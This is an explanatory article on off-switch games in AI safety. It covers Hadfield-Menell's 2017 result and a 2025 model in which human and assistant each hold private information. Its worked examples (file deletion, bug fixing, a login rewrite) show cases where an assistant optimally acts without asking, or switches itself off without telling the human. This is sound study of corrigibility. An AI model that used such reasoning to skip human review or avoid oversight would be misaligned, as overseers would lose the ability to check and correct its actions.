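# Off-switch games in which the human and the AI each hold private information

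## The off-switch game and its assumption about who knows what

An off-switch game is a mathematical model of an AI assistant and a human who can turn it off. The assistant is considering an action, and it can act at once, wait and leave the human free to stop it, or switch itself off. AI safety researchers use these games to work out when an assistant has a reason to leave its off switch working. In the earliest version, the human knows everything that matters to the decision, but in later versions the human and the assistant each have information the other lacks.

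Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete some files from her computer. The assistant has a short program for the job, but it works on only one of the two operating system versions she might have. The assistant knows which version the program needs but not which one she has. She knows her version but cannot read code, so she cannot tell whether the program will work on it. The program deletes the files on the right version but may crash the computer on the wrong one. Together they know enough to decide correctly every time whether to run it, but neither knows enough alone.

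A 2017 theorem seems to support the common view that the assistant should ask before it runs the program, but it covers only a user who knows everything that her assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption, and its model describes cases like the one above.

### The original game

The worry behind the game is that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked whether an assistant still has this reason if it works for the human's benefit and is unsure what would benefit her.

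The assistant moves first. It can act (a), wait for the human's decision (w(a)), or switch itself off (s). Only if it waits does the human have a real choice, which is to let the action go ahead or to press the switch. Write U_a for the value of the action to the human, and count shutdown as zero. The payoffs are then:

| Assistant's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
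| Wait, w(a) | 0 | U_a |
| Act, a | U_a | U_a |
| Switch off, s | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U_a. The assistant has only a probability distribution over it, because people cannot write down their preferences fully and correctly, however much they explain.

A rational human allows the action when U_a is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting therefore brings the larger of U_a and 0, case by case. An assistant that decides alone has to make one choice for all cases, and the best it can get is the larger of the average E[U_a] and 0. The difference is its incentive to wait:

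Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0)

Δ is never negative. If the action looks good on average, Δ equals the expected loss that the human's veto prevents. If it looks bad on average, Δ equals the expected gain that her approval makes possible. Whenever the assistant gives some probability to both U_a > 0 and U_a < 0, Δ is strictly positive, so waiting is the only best move. This is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

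*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she rejects, which have probability 0.4 and would have been worth −20 on average. Asking is still worth more when Rob is more confident, though the gain is smaller. If he considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, he is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and asking is worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once.

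The human's decision is worth waiting for because it carries information about U_a. If lightning shut the assistant down in some fixed share of cases, whatever the action was worth, waiting would yield only a fraction of E[U_a], and the assistant would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a classic theorem that free information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected payoff.

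The game is an instance of a framework from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff but only the human observes the parameters that determine it. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so neither behaviour has to be programmed in. Researchers now mostly call such games assistance games.

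### The human who knows everything the assistant knows

The proof depends on the human allowing the action exactly when U_a is at least zero, so she must know the sign of U_a. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) makes this assumption explicit in its restatement of the game. Nature picks the value of the action, and the human sees it but the assistant does not. In the paper, the human knows her utility function "by definition".

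This is a fair idealisation for preferences. People misjudge what they want, but the user surely knows better than her assistant how much she would mind a crashed computer. However, U_a is the value of the action's outcome, which depends both on her preferences and on facts about which system is running and what the program does on it. The user may know exactly how much she values clean storage and how much she would mind a crash, but have no idea which of them this program would produce. The original game combines the preference and the facts in a single number and assumes that the human knows it.

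Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that the human and the machine may have different information about the world, and that a machine without some key fact may choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. This is a good argument for an off switch even on a machine that knows its owner's preferences perfectly. But their model doesn't include facts that the machine has and the human lacks, and they leave the case of a human who is unsure of the machine's plans to future work.

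The direction of the information gap matters because an assistant that has seen only what the human has also seen can add nothing to her decision, so leaving the decision to her loses nothing. If the assistant has seen something she hasn't, she may stop a good action or allow a bad one. Waiting for her decision still makes use of what she knows, but it may waste what the assistant knows. This trade-off doesn't arise in the theorem, which assumes that the human has seen everything the assistant has.

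The one-sided arrangement is also common outside this game. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that earlier analyses of assistance games let both players see the full state of the world and hid only the reward from the assistant. Recent work on other questions often still gives the human more information. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how the two players learn over repeated rounds when the human observes the hidden state and the assistant observes only what she does. Such models fit an assistant that is new to its user's tastes, but they fit the systems that make people worry about off switches much less well. As Garber and colleagues argue, a machine powerful enough to be hard to shut down may well also have faster computation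 and more sensors than its overseer, and so see things that she does not.

### The game with private information on both sides

The partially observable off-switch game keeps the moves of the original and changes what the players know. It runs as follows.

1. Nature draws a state S from a set of possible states, according to a prior, P_0, which gives the probability of each state before anyone has seen anything.
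2. Each player receives a private observation, O_H for the human and O_A for the assistant. A joint distribution gives the probability of every pair of observations in every state.
3. The assistant, having seen only O_A, acts (a), waits (w(a)) or switches itself off (OFF).
4. If the assistant waited, the human, having seen only O_H, lets the action go ahead (ON) or switches the assistant off (OFF).
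5. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action went ahead, by either route, and u_o(S) if it did not.

In the file example, a state consists of the user's operating system version and the version the program fits. If each has two equally likely values and the two are independent, there are four states, each with probability one quarter. The human observes the user's version, and the assistant observes the version the program fits. The payoff u_a is positive when the versions match and negative when they do not, and u_o is zero in every state.

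Observations can be inexact. The user might misremember her version, or the assistant's check of the code might be wrong one time in ten, and the joint distribution would include those error rates. The distribution has to be joint because the two observations can be related. For example, if the assistant had looked briefly at an old settings file before writing its program, the type of program would be a clue to the user's system.

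Shutdown no longer has to be worth zero, because u_o can vary with the state. Files left in place, for example, might be harmless in one state and a security risk in another. Only the difference u_a − u_o matters for choosing between policies, since the players receive u_o as a baseline whatever they do. The human's preferences are still included, as a part of the state that she observes. The original game is the special case in which the state is her preference, she observes it, the assistant observes nothing useful, and u_o is zero.

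This game is a special case of the partially observable assistance game. In the general version described by Emmons and colleagues, play can last many steps, only the human sees the reward parameter, and actions can change both the world and what the other player observes. The off-switch version has only one proposed action and one decision about it, and neither player can influence the observations.

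### Optimal policy pairs

A policy is a rule that fixes a player's move for every observation the player might receive. An optimal policy pair consists of one policy for each player, chosen together to give the highest possible expected payoff. It is as if the human and the assistant agreed on the best joint plan before either had observed anything.

Two features of the model make this a sensible standard. First, the players receive the same payoff in every outcome, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Second, the structure of the game is common knowledge. Both players know the prior, the distribution of observations and the payoffs, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. A human who knows the assistant's policy can therefore work out what a request from it implies.

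Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The players share a payoff, so a change that helped one would help both, and the pair would not have been optimal. But some Nash equilibria are not optimal. In the original game, for example, an action might look bad on average but have some chance of being good. If the assistant always switches itself off and the human would refuse any request, neither can do better by changing policy alone. Both would do better if the assistant waited and the human judged the action on its merits. Optimal pairs exclude coordination failures like this one, so they cannot be the reason an assistant in an optimal pair acts without asking.

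The analysis can also ignore policies that involve chance. Hold the human's policy fixed and suppose that the assistant, on some observation, tosses a coin between waiting and acting. Its expected payoff is the average of the expected payoffs of the two moves, which is never higher than the larger of them. So the assistant can always take the better move and lose nothing, and neither does the human, because they share the same payoff. The same argument then applies to her policy. Garber and colleagues also prove that every optimal pair of policies that uses chance is a mixture of optimal deterministic pairs, so if exactly one deterministic pair is optimal, it is the only optimal pair. They assume finitely many states and observations, which makes the number of deterministic pairs finite. In the files example, the assistant has nine policies and the human has four, giving 36 pairs, few enough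 to check by hand.

### Simplifying assumptions

Garber and colleagues assume free feedback, a single round, a rational human and shared payoffs. Each assumption makes waiting for the human's decision more attractive than it would often be in practice. Together they help isolate the effect of private information, because an assistant that still declines to wait cannot be doing so to save time, to protect its future or to pursue a goal of its own.

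Asking for feedback doesn't lower the payoff in the game, because the players receive u_a whether the assistant acts alone or asks first. In practice, requests take up someone's attention. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave's 2022 essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that is practically useless because it asks whether it should shut off before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. The single round also matters, because shutdown then prevents only the action at hand. Over many rounds, an assistant that is off can neither learn nor help later.

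The assumption that the human is rational has received the most attention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves relaxed it by modeling a human who errs at random, most often when little is at stake. They found that waiting is better than acting only if the assistant's uncertainty is large enough to make up for her mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. In the more general treatment by Wängberg and colleagues, which allows any beliefs and any pattern of error, acting is better than waiting when the good actions the human would wrongly block outweigh the bad ones she would rightly block. The partially observable game assumes a rational human again. She makes the best possible use of what she has seen, so any mistakes come from what she could not see.

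The assumption of shared payoffs is probably the most contentious. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from the premise that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and that people will want it to accept correction despite them. An assistant that is mistaken about the human's payoff does not share that payoff in the sense the theorem requires.

The original result also depends on assumptions about the assistant's own reasoning, which are easier to overlook. Neth points out that the assistant must maximise expected utility and be certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An assistant that gives special weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would at best approximate it. The assistant also has to receive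 the human's answer correctly. If a noisy channel can turn her "no" into a "yes", an assistant that is confident of the action may do better to go ahead without asking.

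## Why an assistant that shares the human's goals may act without asking

The user in the file example can't read code, so she will sometimes refuse a program that would have worked. This is enough reason for an assistant that shares her goals exactly to act without asking. Garber and colleagues show this by putting numbers on the example, which they call the file deletion game.

### The file deletion game

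The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the program is either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. As before, all four combinations are equally likely. The players have no way to send each other messages. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| The user sees | Assistant sees legacy code | Assistant sees modern code |
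|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

A working program is worth more on version 2.0 because that version runs faster. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code does little harm when it fails on version 2.0.

Suppose the assistant always waits. The user then learns nothing from its request, because she would get one whatever the code was, so she has to judge by the version alone. The program is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she lets it run only on 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

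Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user still says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0. The only change is that legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, for +3. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

When the assistant has seen legacy code, running the program is worth +1 on average. If the assistant waits, the user will say no on version 1.0, where the program would have worked, and yes on version 2.0, where it will fail, so waiting is worth −1/2. That is worse even than switching itself off. With modern code, her answers are right on both versions, so waiting is worth 5/2 and running the program at once is worth 0. The user's answers are the best that someone who can't tell the two kinds of code apart could give.

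No other pair of policies earns as much as 7/4. The table below gives the expected payoff of each of the assistant's nine policies when the user makes her best reply to it.

| | Runs modern code | Waits with modern code | Switches off with modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs legacy code** | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| **Waits with legacy code** | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Switches off with legacy code** | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

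Always waiting comes third. The incentive formula from the original game, applied to each type of code separately, gives a gain from waiting of 1/2 for legacy code and 5/2 for modern code, and a pair that collected both gains would earn 2. But the formula assumes that the user knows what the program will do. To collect the gain on legacy code, she has to say yes on 1.0 and no on 2.0, and for modern code she has to do the opposite. She can't do both without knowing which code she has been asked about, so the pair does best to give up the smaller gain.

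### What a request tells the human

Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a form of implicit communication. If the assistant waits only when the code is modern, a user who knows this policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. She learns nothing from a request if the assistant always waits.

The message is at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, however many observations the assistant could have made. Its policy divides those observations into ones on which it waits and ones on which it doesn't, and from a request the human learns only that the observation is in the first group. She might also learn something when the assistant acts or switches itself off, but by then she has no move left. To make its requests more informative, the assistant has to wait on fewer observations.

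In the best policy pair for the file deletion game, this information does not change the user's answers. She would say no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0 anyway, and the request only makes her certain that she is right. Her answers would change under the opposite convention, in which the assistant waits only with legacy code. She should then say yes on 1.0 and no on 2.0, the reverse of what she would choose from the averages. This second pair earns 3/4, and neither player can improve on it alone. If the assistant started asking about modern code too, she would approve the program that crashes her computer. If she changed her answers, she would approve legacy code where it fails and block it where it works.

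Team theory studies decision makers who share an objective but act on different information. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts a result by the economist Roy Radner: if a team's problem is suitably smooth and convex, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. That guarantee does not hold in the off-switch game, because its moves are all-or-nothing. The pair stuck at 3/4 could reach 7/4, but only if both players changed their policies together.

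The better convention also depends on the probability p that the code is legacy. Waiting only with modern code earns (5 − 3p)/2, and waiting only with legacy code earns 3p/2, so waiting with modern code is better when p is below 5/6. Above 5/6, modern code is so rare that the pair does better if the assistant waits with legacy code instead. The assistant then decides about modern code without asking, and since that code is worth 0 on average, running it and switching off are equally good. Always waiting is not optimal for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

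### Which outcomes the pair can reach

The payoff table also shows how private information works more generally. Its rows are the human's possible observations and its columns are the assistant's, so each cell represents a pair of observations. The value of a cell is the expected difference in payoff between acting and not acting, u_a − u_o, given both observations. In the file deletion game, the two observations together determine the state, but in other games they may leave some uncertainty that neither player can resolve.

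Each of the assistant's moves affects a whole column, because the column is all it sees. If it acts, the action happens in every cell of the column, and if it switches itself off, the action happens in none of them. If it waits, the action happens in the rows where the human says yes. She has to use the same rows for every column on which the assistant waits, since she can't see which of them she is in. The action therefore happens in some whole columns plus one block, where the waiting columns cross the rows in which she says yes. In symbols, if the assistant acts on the set of observations C_a and waits on C_w, and the human says yes on the set R, the action happens in

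G = (Ω_H × C_a) ∪ (R × C_w)

where Ω_H is the set of all the human's observations. The expected payoff is the total value of the cells in G, each weighted by its probability, plus the baseline E[u_o].

The file deletion game has four cells, so there are 16 possible sets of cells in which the code runs. The players can reach 14 of them, all except the two diagonals. One of the diagonals is the set they want, in which only legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0 run. Before averaging, adding legacy code on 2.0 to that set lowers the payoff by 1, leaving out legacy code on 1.0 lowers it by 3, and either mistake with modern code lowers it by 5. The players therefore do best by adding legacy code on 2.0. Only one policy pair produces that set, and in it the assistant runs legacy code without asking.

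Garber and colleagues explain their results by noting that an optimal pair takes the action in the best set of states that its information makes accessible, and that this set determines how often the assistant waits. If both types of code worked on version 2.0 and crashed version 1.0, the good cells would fill the bottom row, and an assistant that always waited would do perfectly. If legacy code worked on both versions and modern code on neither, the good cells would fill a column, and the assistant could decide everything alone. Each player has the same information in these variants as in the original, so the change in deference comes entirely from the payoffs.

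A small change in payoffs can also make the assistant switch itself off. Once the human's answers are fixed, the assistant can treat each column separately. Waiting is better than acting if the payoffs in the cells where she would stop the action add up to a loss, and better than switching off if the payoffs in the cells where she would allow it add up to a gain. The first test has the same form as the condition that Wängberg and colleagues found for a human who makes mistakes. With legacy code, waiting fails both tests, because she would stop the +3 and allow the −1. Acting is then better than switching off, because the column total is +2. If the payoff for legacy code on version 2.0 were −4, the total would be −1, and the assistant would do best to switch itself off without telling her about the program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found no incentive for this when the human is rational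 and knows the value of the action.

The same geometry appears in a later model by Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, where asking for oversight carries a penalty. In one example, an AI coding agent proposes to rewrite the login system of a company's software. It inspects the code and finds a hidden flaw that the rewrite would expose, causing some logins to fail. The chief executive who supervises it can't see the flaw, and the agent doesn't know whether she cares more about reliability or performance. A policy pair in this model specifies which findings lead the AI to ask and which preferences lead the human to step in. She can correct the AI only when its finding is one it asks about and her preference is one that leads her to step in. In the simplest version, if she is likely enough to want to stop a flawed rewrite, the best plan is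 for the AI to ask only when it has found a flaw. Sound rewrites then go ahead without review, so she can infer a flaw from a request, and the AI avoids the penalty when there is no flaw.

### When one player's observation is redundant

In the file deletion game, each player's observation adds information to the other's. Garber and colleagues also analyze the case where one player's observation adds none. They call the assistant's observation redundant if it carries no further information about the state, given what the human has seen. Formally, O_A is independent of S given O_H. For example, the user might see the full version number of her system while the assistant sees only the first digit. The assistant's observation could also be a noisy copy of hers, such as a log that misreports the version at random. This observation is redundant even if she doesn't know what the log reported, because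 reading it would add nothing to what she knows about the version. The definition for the human's observation is the same with the roles reversed.

Their Proposition 4.3 has two parts:

- If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits.
- If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never waits.

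The table of cells gives a short proof. If the assistant's observation is redundant, learning it never changes the action's expected value for someone who already knows the human's observation, so all the cells in a row have the same value. The good cells therefore fill whole rows, and if the assistant always waits, the human can say yes in exactly those rows. This is optimal because no pair of policies can do better than acting in every good cell and no bad one. If the human's observation is redundant, all the cells in a column have the same value. The good cells then fill whole columns, and the assistant can act in those and switch itself off in the rest.

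Garber and colleagues prove the proposition differently. They first consider the case where the human can work out exactly what the assistant saw. She can then reproduce the outcome of any policy pair herself, so the assistant may as well always wait. For the case where the assistant sees a noisy copy of the human's observation, they compare the real game with one in which it sees exactly what she sees. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) shows when one arrangement of information is at least as good as another for players who share a payoff. This result implies that the best payoff in the real game can't exceed the best payoff in the comparison game. The comparison game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits, so only the human's observation affects the players' actions. That pair earns the same payoff in the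 real game, so it must be optimal there too.

The proposition establishes only that some optimal pair has the assistant always waiting, or never waiting, and other pairs may also be optimal. Suppose both players see the version and neither sees the code. Both observations are redundant, so both parts of the proposition apply. The assistant can wait and let the user approve the program on 2.0, or it can run the program itself on 2.0 and switch itself off on 1.0. The pair earns 1 either way. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a similar tie in the original game, where an assistant that already knows the value of the action is indifferent between proposing it and taking it. If asking reduced the payoff even slightly, the assistant would do better not to ask in such cases.

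This makes the proposition weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that a rational AI "always defers to a more informed human". The stronger claim does hold if the assistant's observation is redundant and, after seeing it, the assistant still thinks the human might have good grounds to say yes or good grounds to say no. The column for that observation then contains both good and bad cells. Acting would include the bad ones and switching off would lose the good ones, so the assistant waits on that observation in every optimal pair. The 2017 theorem has a matching condition for a strict incentive.

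The redundancy result extends that theorem to a human who doesn't know the full state. If the assistant in the file deletion game hasn't looked at the code, the user still sees only the version, so she says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0, blocking some programs that would have worked and allowing some that fail. An assistant that always waits still earns 1, but now 1 is the most that any pair can earn. Although she is wrong half the time, the assistant has no reason to override her because it can't tell when she is wrong. Once it has seen the code, it can correct one of her mistakes by acting without asking. So the assistant has a reason to wait for the human if she knows everything relevant that it does, even if she doesn't know the full state.

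Garber and colleagues also prove a version of the result for particular observations, which is useful because in practice neither player is likely to know more than the other about everything. If some of the assistant's observations reveal exactly what the human has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't wait after making them. There is also an optimal pair in which the assistant waits after any observation that tells it the human knows exactly what the assistant has seen.

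For the second of these, it isn't enough that the human knows. Suppose half of all legacy programs, whatever the system version, show the user a notice that identifies them. If the assistant can tell when the notice has appeared, it should wait in those cases, because the user will then answer correctly, and go on running the other legacy programs at once. If it can't tell, waiting with legacy code would get correct answers when the user has seen the notice and wrong ones when she hasn't. With the payoffs above, waiting would be worth 1/2 on average and running the program 1, so the assistant would do best to run all legacy code without asking, even when the user knows what it is.

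## How a better-informed human or a less-informed assistant can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that showing the human more, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less. This may seem surprising, because the assistant can always wait if its own observation is redundant and never needs to wait if the human's observation is redundant. Most cases lie between these extremes.

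Here, "less often" has a strict meaning. The assistant waits less often under a new policy if it no longer waits after some of the observations that used to make it wait, and doesn't wait after any new ones.

### What more information guarantees

More information can make the assistant wait more or less often, but it can never lower the payoff of an optimal policy pair. Stating this exactly requires a way to compare what two sets of observations reveal.

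For a single decision-maker, the comparison goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment here is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. One experiment can be better than another in two senses. It can be more useful, meaning that it lets a person do at least as well whatever the options and payoffs are. It can also be less noisy, meaning that a person could turn its results into the other's by adding random error or deleting detail. For example, seeing that a system is version 1.1 is better than seeing only the first digit, because a user can ignore the last digit but can't recover it if it's missing. The statisticians Sherman and Stein proved that the two senses always agree for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that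 restriction.

Noise can be added to either player's observation, and it matters how the noise in one relates to the noise in the other. Garber and colleagues take their definitions for the two-player case from Lehrer and colleagues. An observation structure is the joint distribution of the two players' observations in each state. A garbling is a rule, possibly random, that replaces each pair of observations with a new pair.

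- A garbling is independent if it changes each player's observation separately, without using the other player's observation and with separate random draws.
- A garbling is coordinated if it first picks one of several independent garblings at random and then applies it. The pick has nothing to do with the state or with what either player saw.

In symbols, a coordinated garbling has the form

ν(· | o_H, o_A) = Σ_i q_i · ν_i^H(· | o_H) · ν_i^A(· | o_A)

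where the weights q_i are probabilities that add up to 1. For example, suppose that one time in ten a power cut blanks both the user's system display and the assistant's code checker. The two failures always come together, so the garbling isn't independent, but it is coordinated.

One observation structure is more informative than another if some coordinated garbling turns it into the other. It is more informative for the human if an independent garbling can do this while leaving the assistant's observation unchanged. Garber and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.7) that one observation structure does at least as well as another in every off-switch game, whatever the prior and the payoffs, if and only if the first is more informative.

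The "if" half has a short proof. Players with the more informative structure can each add the noise to their own observation, then follow the policies that were optimal under the less informative structure. This earns exactly the old optimal payoff. If the garbling is coordinated, adding the noise also requires a shared random draw, which the game doesn't provide. The players can do without it because the old payoff is an average over the possible draws, so at least one draw earns that much or more, and they can agree in advance to play as if it had come up. The best pair of policies under the more informative structure therefore earns at least as much as the old optimum.

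The argument holds only if the human plays her part in the optimal pair of strategies. If she infers nothing from the assistant's requests, learning more can lower the payoff.

### Noise that tells the human something

The theorem would be false if it allowed every kind of garbling. Garber and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Lehrer and colleagues. The state is a pair of digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The action is worth +2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match, and not acting is worth 0.

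Suppose first that the human sees one digit and the assistant the other:

| Human's digit | Assistant's digit is 1 | Assistant's digit is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 |

As in the file deletion game, the good cells lie on a diagonal, so the players cannot act in both without also acting in a bad cell. Their best option is to accept one bad cell. For example, the assistant acts when its digit is 1 and waits when it is 2, and the human approves only when her digit is 1. The expected payoff is (−1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3/4.

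Now suppose that a device reads both digits and reports to the human only whether they differ, while the assistant sees nothing. The assistant waits, the human approves exactly when the digits differ, and the payoff rises to (2 + 2)/4 = 1. Yet the device's report is a garbling of the original observations, because it depends only on those two digits and loses information about them, since nobody could recover the digits from the word "same".

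The payoff can rise because the device combines the observations before discarding any information. The human's new observation depends on the assistant's digit, so she could not have produced it from her old observation alone. A coordinated garbling cannot do this because, whichever pick it makes, her new observation depends only on her old one.

Neither structure in this example is more informative than the other, and which is better depends on the game. If the action were worth +1 when the human's digit is 1 and −1 when it is 2, a human who sees her digit would earn 1/2. A human who knows only whether the digits differ would earn 0, and the assistant couldn't help her because it sees nothing.

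### Where the converse fails

The "only if" half of the theorem can fail when we consider only off-switch games. Lehrer and colleagues proved their result for common-payoff games in which players may have any number of actions. An off-switch game has only two outcomes, the action happening or not happening, so one information structure can do at least as well as another in every off-switch game without being more informative.

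Blackwell had already introduced weaker comparisons in 1953, which cover only problems with a limited number of options. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, illustrate the difference with three states and two reports about them, neither of which is a noisy version of the other. An all-or-nothing report reveals the state half of the time and is blank otherwise. An elimination report always rules out one of the two false states, chosen with equal probability.

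If the task is to name a state that is not the true one, which is a choice among three options, the elimination report always leads to success. With the all-or-nothing report and equally likely states, the decision-maker has to guess half of the time, and a third of the guesses fail. But if there are only two options, the all-or-nothing report is never worse. Write d_1, d_2 and d_3 for the difference in payoff between acting and not acting in each state, multiplied by the state's probability, and x⁺ for the larger of x and 0. Measured from the payoff of never acting, the two reports are worth:

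- All-or-nothing: ½[d_1⁺ + d_2⁺ + d_3⁺ + (d_1 + d_2 + d_3)⁺]
- Elimination: ½[(d_1 + d_2)⁺ + (d_1 + d_3)⁺ + (d_2 + d_3)⁺]

Going through the possible signs of the three numbers confirms that the value of the all-or-nothing report is always at least as large.

This becomes an off-switch game if the human sees nothing and the assistant gets one of the reports. Her answer is then always the same, so the assistant in effect chooses alone between acting and not acting. The all-or-nothing report therefore does at least as well in every such game, although it isn't more informative. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, notes that the two-option comparison agrees with Blackwell's full one when there are two states and is weaker when there are more. The results about deference rely only on the "if" half, which is correct.

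### A human who learns her full version number

The payoff, then, can only gain from information. To show that waiting can fall, Garber and colleagues use a variant of the file deletion game. The user's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely. The code is equally likely to be type A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0, and its type is independent of her version. The assistant sees the type. Running the code is worth:

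| User's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of her version. If it is 2, both types work and she says yes. If it is 1, running the code is worth an average of −1/2 with type A and −1 with type B, so she says no whatever she infers from the request. The assistant does best to wait on both types. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

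If she instead sees the full version number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1. In the only optimal pair, she says no on 1.0 and yes on 1.1 and 2.0, while the assistant still waits with type B but runs type A at once. The code runs in every case except type B on version 1.0, where it would have lost 5, and the payoff rises to 4/3.

The assistant's policy changes because her answers change. The table gives the expected payoff of acting and of waiting for each type of code.

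| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wait, if she sees the first digit | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, if she sees the full number | 1/3 | 2 |

The extra digit makes her a much better judge of type B, because she now approves it on 1.1, where it works. But she can't see the type, so she would also approve type A on 1.1, where it fails. Her old rule of refusing everything on version 1 was crude, but it stopped type A from running there. Without that rule, asking her about type A is worse than simply running the code.

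If the assistant kept asking about everything once she could see the full number, they would earn 7/6, which is more than the 1 they earned before but less than 4/3. The shortfall of 1/6 comes entirely from type A on version 1.0, where the code would have worked but she says no. So even if a designer required the assistant to wait every time, showing her the extra digit would still help in this game, though not as much.

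With the other payoffs unchanged, telling the user more about her computer makes the assistant ask less whenever the loss x from running type A on version 1.1 is between 1 and 4, not just when it is 2. If she sees only the first digit, the assistant's only optimal policy is to wait on both types whenever x is more than 1. If she sees the full number, the only optimal pair of policies has the assistant run type A at once whenever x is less than 4.

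### An assistant that can't tell some bugs from many

The other half of the natural expectation is that an assistant with less information should wait more. Garber and colleagues refute it with an assistant that fixes bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is a novice or an expert, with equal probability, and knows which she is. The code has few, some or many bugs, each with probability one third whatever her skill. The proposed action is to try to fix all the bugs, which sometimes introduces new ones. It is worth:

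| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A novice always gains from the attempt, but an expert gains only when there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell all three levels apart, the pair can play perfectly. When there are few or some bugs, the assistant waits, and the human says yes if she is a novice and no if she is an expert. When there are many bugs, the assistant goes ahead without asking. The attempt happens in exactly the four cases where it helps, for a payoff of (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

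Suppose instead that the assistant can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, so it has to treat "some" and "many" alike. Given the programmer's answers, waiting and acting differ only in what happens to experts. Waiting would spare them a loss of 1 when there are some bugs but deny them a gain of 2 when there are many. The gain is larger, so the assistant acts. It now waits only when there are few bugs, and the payoff is 5/3. Having less information reduces the share of cases in which it waits from two thirds to one third.

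Here too, the result holds for a range of payoffs. If an expert with some bugs lost y instead of 1, the less informed assistant would wait less for any y between 0 and 2. If y were above 2, the possible harm to experts would outweigh the benefit, and the assistant would always wait.

In this example, the human gives the same answers throughout, but the assistant can't pick out the cases in which her answer would be useful. When her answers stay the same, the effect of giving the assistant finer information depends on what it was doing before. If it was acting on a mixed group of cases without asking, being able to sort them may give it a reason to ask about some. If it was asking about all of them, it may now have a reason to act on some without asking, as with legacy code in the original file deletion game.

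### Why waiting doesn't rise and fall with information

Both examples can be extended until one player knows everything the other does. At those extremes, the redundancy result determines what the assistant can do. In between, the assistant sometimes waits more and sometimes less, but the payoff never falls.

| Game | What the player sees | Share of cases in which the assistant waits | Expected payoff |
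|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion, varying what the human sees | Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| | First digit | 1 | 1 |
| | Full version number | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| | Full version number and code type | 1 | 5/3 |
| Bug fixing, varying what the assistant sees | Nothing | 1 | 3/2 |
| | Few bugs, or more than a few | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| | Few, some or many bugs | 2/3 | 11/6 |
| | Number of bugs and programmer's skill | 0 | 11/6 |

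(Where the share is 0, the assistant never needs to wait, though on some observations waiting would do equally well.)

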